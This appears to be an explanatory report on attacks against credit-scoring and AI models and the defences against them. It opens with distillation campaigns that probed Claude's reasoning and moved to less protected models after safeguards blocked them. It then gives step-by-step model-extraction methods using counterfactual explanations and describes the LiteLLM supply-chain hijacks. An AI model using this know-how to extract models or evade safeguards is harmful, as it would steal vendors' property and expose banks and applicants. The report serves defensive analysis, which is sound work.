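In the campaigns against language models, attackers adapted when their first methods failed. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second set when Anthropic banned them. Another company sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger attack. Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's strongest public model because of its safeguards, then switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model that Zhipu's staff considered less protected.

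Defences have improved since then. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new measures, including restrictions on editing earlier parts of a conversation and software that detects extraction attempts, cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies measured their own defences, and attackers had had only weeks to adapt. The measures also mainly protect reasoning text, so they offer little guidance on protecting a credit score.

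Strong defences also cost money. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who were paying customers. A scoring vendor has the same conflict of interest when a large client's queries start to look odd.

Account checks should work better for a scoring vendor than for an AI company with millions of users. The vendor sells to a limited number of firms and can verify each one, tie queries to named staff and write a ban on copying into the contract. It can also compare traffic across clients to detect several working together. These checks would stop fake companies, but not a genuine client that copies the model or a thief using a client's credentials.

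### Altered answers and watermarks

The US agencies advise AI companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. They also warn that the Chinese companies check the quality of the data they collect to detect such measures. Altering responses poses a more serious risk to honest people in credit scoring, where an altered score could get someone refused a loan if the vendor's suspicion is wrong or the suspected client is also scoring real applicants.

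Watermarking is meant to help a model's owner prove ownership after someone has copied it. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, and a suspect model that gives the same answers is probably a copy. Jagielski and Papernot compare watermarking to the digital rights management used for music and films. They present it as a fallback because preventing extraction may be impossible when an attacker can make enough queries and the answers are accurate.

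Secret inputs for a watermark are hard to choose for a credit model. If they resemble real applications, a real applicant may receive the deliberately odd answer. If they are impossible records, a client that copies the model from its normal traffic will never query them, so its copy may not learn the watermark. The owner must also be able to query the suspect model. That may be possible if a rival sells scores, but the bank can't query a copy that a fraud ring uses privately to plan applications.

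## What explanations of credit decisions reveal about the model

A lender can hide its model's scores from applicants, but it usually has to give reasons when it refuses someone. Accurate reasons reveal something about how the model works, and how much they reveal depends on their form. If the toy lender gives "income" as the reason, it reveals one feature the model uses. If it promises approval at any income above 6, it also reveals a point on the boundary between approval and refusal.

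### What the law requires

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific reasons or notice of the right to request them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, these must be the principal reasons, and each must be a factor that the lender's system actually scored. The bureau thinks that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that the lender cannot just report that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

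The bureau accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose people who only just pass at the toy lender have an average income of 4, utilisation of 0.5 and no late payments. The declined applicant, with an income of 3, utilisation of 0.6 and one late payment, scores 0.8 points lower than they do on late payments, 0.5 lower on income and 0.2 lower on utilisation. The notice could list the factors in that order, and a reader would learn the order but not the weights, the averages or the cut-off.

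A second US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that refuse credit to disclose any credit score they used, with up to four or five key factors that affected the score. If a lender relies heavily on a credit bureau's score, refused applicants who compare their letters could estimate the lender's minimum score.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2022 guidance on notices explaining credit decisions made with complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (Forvis Mazars, 2025) also lists a later circular on the same notices. The withdrawal did not change the regulation, so lenders still have to give specific reasons.

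The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, and that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough.

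The judgment also refers to explaining the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but a lender could probably comply by describing the effect of a higher income, without calculating the smallest change that would have altered the decision.

Companies cannot simply refuse to explain credit decisions by citing trade secrets. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to this information on that ground, according to Lawyersweek's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Where secrets are at stake, a court or regulator can examine the material in private, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains. The duty to explain can also apply to companies that only sell scores. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*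 cites a 2023 ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

The EU AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system clear enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, so it governs what a vendor gives a bank. Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives that right. Neither article mentions counterfactual explanations, so a lender in the US or the EU that offers them goes beyond the wording of these laws.

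### What one counterfactual reveals

If only income can change, the counterfactual explanation for the toy applicant is an income just above 6. This is also the adversarial input from the earlier example, because both come from searching for the smallest change that reverses the decision. A dishonest applicant who receives this explanation needs no surrogate model or further queries to know what income to claim. The lender can protect itself by checking the income on the next application.

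Several such letters can reveal the whole rule. The toy lender declines anyone whose income is at or below 2 + 4 × utilisation + 1.6 × late payments. Applicants don't know the three numbers in this formula, but three refused applicants with sufficiently different records could work them out by comparing the incomes in their letters. A broker who sees clients' letters and credit reports could do the same for a larger linear model, with roughly one letter per feature.

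*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many queries an attacker needs when a service returns the exact nearest counterfactual. The results cover logistic regression. If the service uses straight-line distance, one counterfactual is enough, because the shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle. The toy applicant reaches the nearest point when income changes by +0.153, utilisation by −0.613 and late payments by −0.245. Dividing these changes by −0.307 gives −0.5, 2.0 and 0.8, the model's three weights. Because the new point lies on the boundary, the attacker can then calculate the constant.

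With other distance measures, an attacker learns less per query. If the service measures distance by adding up the changes to all the fields, the nearest counterfactual can always be one that changes a single field, which doesn't reveal the weights of the others. The attacker then needs p + 1 counterfactuals for p features. The paper also covers robust counterfactuals, which lie far enough past the boundary to remain valid after small changes. The table applies the paper's bounds to the toy lender and includes the earlier results for comparison.

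| What the service returns | Queries to recover the toy lender's rule |
|---|---|
| Decision only | 33 |
| Precise probability | 4 |
| Nearest counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1 |
| Nearest counterfactual, sum of changes or largest change | 4 |
| Robust counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1, plus 1 ordinary query |
| Robust counterfactual, sum of changes or largest change | 4, plus 4 ordinary queries |

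These bounds assume that every combination of numbers is a valid record. The change suggested in the single-query example is impossible, because it would take utilisation slightly below zero and leave the applicant with about three-quarters of a late payment. A lender that suggests only feasible changes would not return it, so the one-query result does not directly apply to that lender. The method using three letters that suggest only a change in income still works.

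### The Tree Reconstruction Attack

Tree models have no single flat boundary, but their boundaries are simple in another way. Each cut-off applies to one feature, so together the cut-offs divide the possible records into boxes, and every record in a box gets the same answer. The Tree Reconstruction Attack by Khouna and colleagues finds these boxes one cut at a time. In their example there are two features, each running from 0 to 1:

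1. Query the centre of the whole space, (0.5, 0.5), and ask for the nearest point with a different answer.
2. The service returns (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature has changed, so the model has a cut-off at 0.4 on that feature.
3. Split the space there, into a part above 0.4 and a part below it.
4. Take the upper part, whose centre is (0.5, 0.7), and ask for the nearest different answer within that part. This reveals a cut-off at 0.7 on the first feature, and the attacker splits again.
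5. If a part contains no different answer, label all of it with the answer at its centre.
6. Continue until every part has a label.

The finished copy gives the same answer as the original for every possible record. The attacker can stop early and use an incomplete copy. The method works on a forest or a boosted model as well as a single tree, because the combined decision still divides the space of possible records into boxes.

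The number of queries depends on how the cut-offs are spread. With n cut-offs across p features, the worst case is O((n/p)^p), which leaves out a multiplier that depends on p. When the cut-offs are spread evenly, the paper's full formula gives 2(1 + n/p)^p − 1 queries, which is 241 for 20 cut-offs on two features and 118,097 for 20 cut-offs on ten.

Khouna and colleagues divide these totals by the number of queries that an all-knowing attacker would need just to prove that a copy is correct. The result is the competitive ratio, a standard measure for algorithms that have to act before they know the whole problem. In the worst case, the all-knowing attacker needs 2n + 1 queries for n cut-offs, or 41 for 20 cut-offs. The ratio is therefore about 6 with two features and 2,880 with ten. The researchers proved that no other attack that repeatedly splits the space can guarantee a better ratio.

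Real models were much easier to copy than the worst case suggests. The researchers trained random forests of 5 to 100 trees on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, and copied them exactly with an average of 74 to 148 queries. Two earlier attacks that trained surrogates on counterfactuals used 3,000 queries each and matched the forests' predictions on 98% to 100% of test records. The researchers fixed that budget in advance, so the earlier attacks may not have needed all of it. The new attack's clearer advantage is that it guarantees an exact copy.

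COMPAS is also an easy target because it has only five features. In tests that included two credit data sets, the attack needed far fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' method on most single decision trees. The gap narrowed for large trees on the data sets with the most features. The experiments did not include boosted models, although the theory covers them.

### Why lenders are a harder target

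Magara and colleagues object that the attack needs a service that will return the nearest counterfactual inside any box the attacker chooses, which deployed services rarely offer. If the attacker could not restrict the search to a box, a query from the lower part of the example could return the cut-off at 0.4 again and reveal nothing new. A refused applicant gets an explanation for one real record and cannot ask about the centre of a box. An online tool that let anyone enter invented records and set a permitted range for every field would come much closer to what the attack needs.

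In *RECAST*, Zhao, Krieger and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to lending. The attacker has a fixed set of records and decisions, receives counterfactuals only for the refusals, and cannot send further queries. One data set was HELOC, which covers applications for credit secured on a home. With 100 records from each class, their method reached a fidelity of 79.8% against a logistic regression, 77.2% against a decision tree and 69.6% against a neural network. A version of the Tree Reconstruction Attack adapted to the same fixed data reached only 70.2% against the decision tree.

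Treating counterfactuals as ordinary approved applicants can make a copy worse. An earlier method that did this had a fidelity of 42.7% against the HELOC neural network, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Most counterfactuals describe people who would barely be approved, so a surrogate trained on them as typical approvals puts the boundary in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues give them less weight. They also found that counterfactuals help most when the copier has few records, and that with enough ordinary decisions a simple surrogate does just as well.

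The researchers intend their method for outside auditors, who could use a copy to check whether a lender treats groups of people differently. A consumer organisation could collect refusal letters for this purpose without the lender's cooperation. But based on the HELOC figures, at least a fifth of the copy's decisions would be wrong, which is too many to rely on it in an individual case.

### Feature rankings and LIME's ranges

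Many explanation tools rank features instead of giving a counterfactual. SHAP scores each feature's contribution to the result. LIME fits a simple model around one record and usually divides numeric features into ranges first, so it might report that an income between 2,100 and 3,400 counted against the applicant. The ends of that range are called bin edges.

An earlier attack, Autolycus, used both kinds of information to choose its queries. In their CUTPURSE study, Magara and colleagues analysed the attack to see which kind helped. They used six data sets, none of them about credit, and five families of model: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests.

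The first test replaced the top-ranked features with features chosen at random. If the rankings were useful, fidelity should have fallen. On average, ranked features did 0.16 percentage points worse than random ones with SHAP and 0.64 points worse with LIME. Individual results ranged from a gain of 9.8 points to a loss of 15.4, with no systematic advantage for the ranked features.

LIME's bin edges raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by 41 points in the best case, a logistic regression trained on crop data. But by default LIME places these edges at the quartiles of a sample of background data, the values that divide the sample into four equal groups, so they contain no information about the model. Attackers who calculated quartiles from their own data did about as well as those who used the service's edges, with an average difference of less than one point. For some crop models,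 they needed only one record per class to do so.

Hiding the edges therefore stops only an attacker who relies on them. Against the logistic regression trained on crop data, hiding them cut Autolycus's fidelity from 80.4% to 39.5%. CUTPURSE, which calculates its own edges and uses no explanations, reached 91.6%. When the attacker had data on fewer than half of the classes, using the service's edges gave about 5 points more fidelity than using the attacker's own. A fraudster could probably estimate income quartiles from public statistics, but might find it harder to estimate quartiles for a lender's internal measures.

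### What hiding explanations achieves, and what it costs

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found no universal ranking of which types of explanation are most dangerous. Exact counterfactuals and gradients, though, are especially useful for copying a model. A gradient shows how fast the score changes with each feature, and a single one gives all the weights of a linear model. In one study of a small image model, 10 gradients were as useful as 1,000 ordinary answers. A lender loses almost nothing by withholding raw gradients, because credit applicants have little use for them.

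At the other extreme, the principal reasons in a US refusal letter resemble a feature ranking with the numbers removed, and rankings did not reliably help attackers in the CUTPURSE tests. Those tests covered only one way of using a ranking, but they give lenders little support for keeping refusal letters vague on security grounds.

Counterfactuals are the difficult case, because the same detail helps both applicants and attackers. Suppose the toy lender tells the declined applicant only that income was a reason. The applicant takes a job that pays 4 instead of 3, reapplies and is declined again, because the income needed was above 6. A US Senate report quoted by Law.co gives two purposes for requiring reasons: to discourage discrimination and to let rejected applicants learn where their credit falls short. Withholding counterfactuals mainly undermines the second purpose.

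How much security a lender gains in return depends on what else it reveals. The gain is almost nothing for a vendor whose precise scores already reveal its model, and larger for a lender that gives applicants only decisions.

Lenders could also make counterfactuals less precise. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test in which adding carefully measured random noise reduced copying to about the level achieved without counterfactuals, while keeping some of their value to users. However, an applicant could then reach the stated income and still be refused. A robust counterfactual avoids this by setting a target safely past the boundary, although the applicant has to earn more than the model requires. For a linear model, it only doubles the number of queries needed to copy the model, so it is better justified as a service to applicants than as a defence. Limiting queries is also less effective when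 each answer reveals so much.

Applicants also have reason to want explanations limited, because explanations can expose personal data. In one test on HELOC data, an attacker used the distance between each person's record and its counterfactual to infer whose records had trained the model. The attack identified 5.1% of the people in the training data and wrongly flagged 1% of those outside it, though in several tests on two other data sets it did little better than chance. Oksuz and colleagues also describe attacks that reconstruct a person's private data from a stolen SHAP report, so lenders should protect explanations as carefully as applications.

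The safest compromise is probably to give each refused applicant one counterfactual based on their own verified record, changing only fields they can act on, and to check those fields when they reapply. Refused applicants could still pool their letters, and the HELOC results suggest that a hundred letters, combined with a hundred approvals, would be enough to build a rough copy of the model. That risk seems tolerable for a lender that verifies income, and much smaller than the risk from an open calculator that provides explanations for any invented record.

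## Vulnerable and hijacked open-source packages

An attacker who can run code on a bank's computers can read the model file directly, along with applicants' records and the passwords to other systems. Limiting what the model's scores and explanations reveal does not prevent this. One way to gain such access is through open-source packages, which are bundles of reusable code that developers download from public indexes. Most machine-learning systems are written in Python, and Python programs usually get their packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI).

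### Flaws, look-alikes and hijacks

A vulnerable package contains a flaw that its own developers introduced by mistake. Attackers who learn about the flaw can use it against any system that runs the package until the system's owner installs a fix. In March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, an open-source framework for websites, published a fix for a critical flaw. Equifax, a large US credit bureau, failed to apply it to one of its sites, and from May attackers used the flaw to steal personal data on about 147 million people.

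A look-alike package is malicious from the start. Someone uploads it under a name that resembles a popular package or an internal tool, then waits for developers to install it or persuades them to. In 2023 the security company Checkmarx described two attacks of this general kind on unnamed banks, both through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. In one, the uploader posed as an employee of the target bank. In the other, the package contained code to steal what customers typed into a particular bank's login page.

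In a hijack, an attacker adds malicious code to a genuine package that people already use. Most malware on the Python Package Index (PyPI) arrives in new packages instead, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), and developers create 700 to 800 new projects there every day. Checking a package's name protects developers from many look-alikes but not from a hijack, because the name and publisher are genuine.

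The same package can be both vulnerable and hijacked. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface. In April 2026 LiteLLM disclosed an accidental flaw in the code that checks users' keys, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. The company learned of it through its bug bounty programme. Attackers also hijacked the package twice in 2026.

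### Dependencies and automatic builds

If a bank's developers choose an agent framework, that framework is a direct dependency of their program. If the framework needs LiteLLM, LiteLLM is an indirect dependency, and the installer downloads it automatically. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* lists several AI tools that rely on LiteLLM, including CrewAI, an agent framework, and MLflow, which teams use to manage machine-learning models. A team that builds only credit-scoring models could therefore have LiteLLM on its computers without knowing it.

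Much of this downloading happens automatically. When a developer changes a program, a build server fetches the dependencies, runs tests and packages the result. If the list of dependencies includes "litellm" without a version number, the server takes the newest version each time. If developers pin the dependency by listing an exact version, the server keeps using that version until someone edits the list. A lock file also records a fingerprint of each file, including those of indirect dependencies, so the server can reject a file whose contents have changed.

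### Why gateways and agent libraries hold valuable credentials

A bank's gateway connects its assistants to the companies that supply the models, so it stores a key for each supplier. Researchers at the security company Sonatype, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, point out that compromising a gateway package lets an attacker collect those keys without breaking into any of the suppliers. The attacker could then query the models at the bank's expense, as resellers did in the distillation campaigns.

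An agent library may have access to more dangerous credentials, because an agent needs permission to act. An agent that investigates fraud alerts may hold a password for a customer database, and one that pays invoices needs access to the payment system. Build servers often hold tokens for publishing software and logging in to the cloud.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The first hijack began with a different product, the open-source security scanner Trivy. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, described how they believed the attackers got from one to the other. Together with Help Net Security's report and PyPI's timeline, their account gives this sequence:

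1. Trivy's maker, Aqua, disclosed an earlier attack on 1 March. It replaced its credentials, but not all at once, so an attacker with one that still worked could have stolen the new ones.
2. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy.
3. LiteLLM's build system downloaded Trivy without pinning a version and ran it to check for security problems. Every step of the build shared one environment, which also held a long-lived token for publishing on PyPI. The malicious scanner could read that token.
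4. On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 straight to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed soon afterwards.
5. PyPI received the first report of malware after 1 hour 19 minutes and quarantined the package about 1 hour 12 minutes later.
6. By 16:00 UTC, LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted both versions.

Because LiteLLM relied on Trivy, a mistake in replacing passwords at the company behind Trivy exposed LiteLLM's users. The scanner needed to read LiteLLM's code, but it didn't need access to the publishing token.

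The attackers never changed the source code on GitHub, so a bank that reviewed it there would not have found the malware. In version 1.82.7, the malware ran when a program loaded certain parts of the package. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026), version 1.82.8 ran it whenever any Python program started on the computer. The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and private keys, sent them to the attackers and installed a backdoor for later access.

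Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours. PyPI runs the index, and its figure fits its download count better than LiteLLM's does. PyPI recorded over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, which would be nearly 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, compared with a usual rate of about 1,700 a minute for all versions of LiteLLM. Over 2 hours 32 minutes, the rate is about 780 a minute, from which PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs were taking the newest version automatically.

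People who had pinned an older version were safe, including users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software with its dependencies already chosen. Researcher Callum McMahon raised the alarm after the malware severely disrupted his computer. Less disruptive malware might have stayed available for longer.

### The October and November compromises

After March, LiteLLM began moving its scans and releases into separate environments, replacing long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones, and signing its Docker images. These changes addressed the weaknesses the first attackers had used but did not prevent a second hijack on 21 October.

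This time, the attack began with a master key that someone had committed to a public code repository in May, according to Wang's *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026). The exposed key led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM's director of security said that the attacker had used one engineer's account to start the release and another's to approve it (The Hacker News, *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, 2026). LiteLLM later warned that some of its early statements were inaccurate, but its final account also refers to three stolen tokens.

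A rule that two people must approve a release offers little protection once an attacker controls two people's accounts. LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0 in October, so the release carried a genuine signature. Users could in principle have noticed that the March release had skipped the usual build process, but that check would not have exposed the October one.

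The malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes, based on the times in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). Docker images stayed up for almost an hour longer, under tags that included "latest" and "main-stable". Users of the official image, who were unaffected in March, could therefore have installed the malware in October by pulling the stable version. The malware also stole the model suppliers' keys from the gateway's database.

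On 17 November, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. They uploaded the second 33 minutes after the first, which PyPI had already quarantined, so the quarantine had not stopped them from publishing. It was still unclear the next day how they had gained publishing access, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026).

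This package has about 190,000 downloads a month, compared with LiteLLM's 95 million. The malware copied stored passwords and also requested new access tokens from Microsoft's cloud service, although investigators could not confirm that it received any. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder, quoted in *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (Markovic, 2026), argues that replacing the stored passwords is therefore not enough. A victim also has to limit which tokens its build servers can request and how long those tokens last.

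### What is known about the effect on financial firms

*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the March attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines. An exposed credential is one that the malware could have read, whether or not anyone has used it.

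Neither PyPI nor LiteLLM identifies an affected bank. Integrity360 names the payments company Stripe as a LiteLLM user, but that is not evidence that Stripe installed a malicious version. In March an FBI official predicted a rise in breach disclosures and extortion over the following weeks. If a bank later suffers a theft through a stolen cloud password, it may have trouble tracing the password to a package that was available for two and a half hours. The harm to financial firms is unknown, and the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that it was small.

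### How AI shortens the time to patch

AI models can now search open-source code for flaws much faster than people can. They also help attackers after a developer publishes a fix, because the changed lines show where the flaw was. LiteLLM gives this as its reason for opening a private registry in November, where it releases fixes for the most severe flaws before publishing them. This helps organisations that use the registry, but everyone else unknowingly runs the flawed version for a little longer.

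*AI and Open Source in Financial Services* (Carter and Ellison, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this affects banks. It summarises a June meeting in London, hosted by the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), of about 50 technology executives, regulators and security specialists. Participants said that attackers used to take months or years to exploit a newly exposed flaw and now take a day. They said that banks, however, could not safely install an emergency fix within a week, because their testing and approval procedures date from a time when attackers moved more slowly. Speakers thought the industry had 18 to 24 months to find and fix its existing flaws before automated attacks could exploit them.

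These are the opinions of people at one meeting, and the report does not explain the basis for the estimate of 18 to 24 months. FINOS also used the meeting to announce a programme that sells banks a share in joint repairs, so it benefits if banks see the problem as urgent. Still, the regulators' and banks' own security bodies have been moving towards a similar view. FS-ISAC's *Sector Risk Advisory* (2026), published in April, tells financial firms to assume that attackers will exploit every known flaw and to fix flaws in "days, not weeks". It warns that with AI, attackers no longer need to choose where to focus, so flaws that banks once ranked as low priority may no longer be safe to leave.

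Slow procedures are only part of the problem. Carter and Ellison report that corporate developers still download vulnerable versions of Log4j, a logging package with a notorious flaw from 2021, tens of millions of times a year, even though they have had years to switch.

AI can also help with repairs. One speaker at the FINOS meeting said that two-thirds to three-quarters of AI-written patches were good enough to use, leaving a quarter to a third for people to reject. Another described tests on more than 37,000 companies' sets of dependencies. Older models often recommended versions that did not exist, so the build failed at once. Newer models made that mistake less often but would confidently describe an outdated set of packages as secure, which is harder to catch because the build does not fail.

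### Waiting or updating at once

Installing every new release as soon as it comes out closes known flaws, but a bank that did so on 21 October 2026 could have installed the malicious version of LiteLLM. The bank could not have spotted the problem by checking where the release came from, because it arrived through the same official channel as a genuine fix.

PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in the past few days. A three-day cooldown would have kept all five malicious versions of LiteLLM and Agent Framework off systems that install from PyPI, because PyPI quarantined each one within three days. It would not have protected anyone who downloaded LiteLLM's Docker image in October, since the setting applies only to the package installer. A cooldown also depends on other people finding the malware first. Security researchers scan new releases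 whether or not anyone installs them, but McMahon found the March malware by running it, and malware that stayed inactive for a week would outlast a three-day cooldown.

Waiting to install updates leaves known flaws open. If attackers start using a flaw after one day, a bank with a three-day cooldown is exposed for at least two days. PyPI therefore advises pairing cooldowns with a scanner that looks for known flaws. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the cooldown for security fixes by default. This exception seems sensible, but it leaves an opening for an attacker who hijacks a release that contains an urgent fix.

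Staying on an old version also carries risks. After the March hijack, LiteLLM told users to return to version 1.82.6 or earlier, or to wait for a later verified release. Version 1.82.6 was free of malware, but it contained the accidental flaw in the code that checks users' keys. A bank that went back to that version and stayed there avoided the credential stealer, but from late April the flaw in its gateway was publicly known.

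FS-ISAC's advisory recommends "controlled delay" before adopting new open-source software or models, and fixing existing software within days. A bank can follow both recommendations when it can tell a new product from a repair, but many releases contain both new features and security fixes.

One way around this is to apply the fix to the version already in use, without the rest of the new code, which developers call backporting. In 2026, LiteLLM backported a fix for another flaw, which under certain conditions let outsiders reach the gateway's management functions without logging in. Many open-source projects lack the staff to maintain old versions, so a new FINOS programme, the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, will have banks share the cost. Carter and Ellison put the contribution at $50,000 to $100,000 per bank, compared with millions for separate contracts, and say that participants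 can receive a fix within hours. The evidence so far comes from early trials on packages such as Bouncy Castle, a widely used encryption library. Banks will also have to trust the alliance's releases, as they do those of their other suppliers.

For most banks, the best default is probably to wait a few days before installing ordinary releases and to move faster only for those that fix a published flaw affecting the bank. An internal mirror, a private copy of the package index that holds only approved versions, lets a bank apply this rule to all its build servers at once. Paulsen recommends an internal mirror and single-use build environments. Single-use environments would limit the damage if an urgent fix turned out to be malicious.

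### A simulation of contagion through AI vendors

A compromised supplier could affect many banks at once. Leytes (2026) simulated this in *Cyber-Financial Contagion* with 60 invented AI vendors and 220 invented banks. The average simulated bank uses about 11 vendors, and the most popular vendor serves 194 of the banks. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells fraud-detection software to banks.

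Each simulated day has three stages. First, a compromised vendor has a 10% chance of infecting each other vendor that shares a bank with it, and an 18% chance of recovering. Second, banks that use a compromised vendor may become impaired, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a higher chance for those that depend more on AI. Third, a bank whose impairment reaches 0.4 passes losses to the banks it has financial ties with:

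loss = exposure × 0.55 × impairment

An impairment of 0.5 and an exposure of $1 billion give a loss of $275 million. A bank defaults when its losses from other banks exceed 94% of its regulatory capital.

The table shows average results from 150 runs, grouped by how critical the first compromised vendor was.

| First vendor compromised | Vendors affected at peak | Banks impaired at peak | Banks in default | Loss ($ billion) |
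|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low criticality | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | 194 |
| Top | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | 1,612 |

Compromising two top vendors together caused an average loss of $3,021 billion. When vendors took twice as long to patch, the loss from a single top vendor rose by 45%, to $2,342 billion. Compromising ten randomly chosen vendors of low criticality impaired about 27 banks but caused almost no loss. Leytes concludes that regulators should consider limits on vendor concentration and firm deadlines for patches.

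The dollar figures depend heavily on how the infection spreads. A typical vendor shares a bank with about 41 others, so Leytes calculates the number that one compromised vendor would infect at the start as:

R₀ = 0.10 × 41 / 0.18 ≈ 22.8

Infection in the simulation therefore reaches most of the 60 vendors from almost any well-connected starting point. But sharing a customer doesn't by itself let one vendor infect another. Trivy's compromise reached LiteLLM because LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build system. Leytes acknowledges that real attacks move through shared code and login systems, which the simulation does not include.

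The assumption that impaired software leads to unpaid debts is just as doubtful. A bank whose fraud model has failed can usually still repay what it owes, but in the simulation its counterparties start losing money before it defaults. In the published algorithm, a bank's impairment can rise but never fall, so no bank can recover by switching to a backup vendor or returning to manual checks. The algorithm also treats a service outage, a tampered model and a data theft alike. The LiteLLM malware stole credentials while the software kept running, so the harm would depend on how the thieves used them.

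Leytes also trained a model to predict which vendors would cause the largest cascades. Its PR-AUC was 0.60, only slightly above the 0.58 of an ordinary boosted model, and Leytes tested it on data from the same simulation. Leytes states that the data do not represent any particular country or vendor and that no result is a forecast for a real institution. The simulation is more useful for comparing scenarios, such as fast and slow patching, than for estimating the cost of a real attack.

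Leytes hopes to replace the invented links with real ones from the reports on technology suppliers that banks now file under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. Those reports cover contracts with suppliers, but a bank has no contract for a free package that a build server downloads as an indirect dependency. A simulation built on the reports could therefore still miss the route that the LiteLLM attackers used.

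## Downloaded models with malicious code or hidden behaviour

A bank can check every software package it installs and still download a dangerous model. The model file may run malicious code when a program loads it, which gives an attacker the same access as a hijacked package. A malware scanner may catch this code. But it cannot detect whether a file with no code contains weights, the numbers a model learns in training, that will make the model misbehave.

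The largest source of public models is Hugging Face, a website that hosted 2.7 million of them in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

### Files that run code when they load

To share a trained model, a developer has to save it to a file. Python's standard tool for this, pickle, saves a list of instructions for rebuilding the model, and the program that loads the file follows them. As Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall*, these instructions can import and call almost any Python function. That lets developers save nearly any kind of model, but it also lets an attacker add a call that runs commands on the computer loading the file. The commands run during loading, before anyone has used the model to score an application.

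Weights-only formats such as Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, contain no executable code, so loading a file only reads numbers into memory. The bank still needs a program to use those numbers, usually from an open-source library, and has to trust that program separately.

Credit models can have the same problem as language models. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how popular machine-learning libraries save their models. The table combines its findings with those of Kellas and colleagues.

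| Format | Typical contents | Can the file run code when it loads? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, joblib | Models from scikit-learn (a general Python library), many neural networks | Yes, by design |
| XGBoost's JSON format | Boosted trees | It holds no code |
| Skops | scikit-learn models | Only with types the user approves |
| ONNX | Models moved between libraries | It allows only a fixed set of operations |
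| Safetensors | Neural-network weights | It holds no code |

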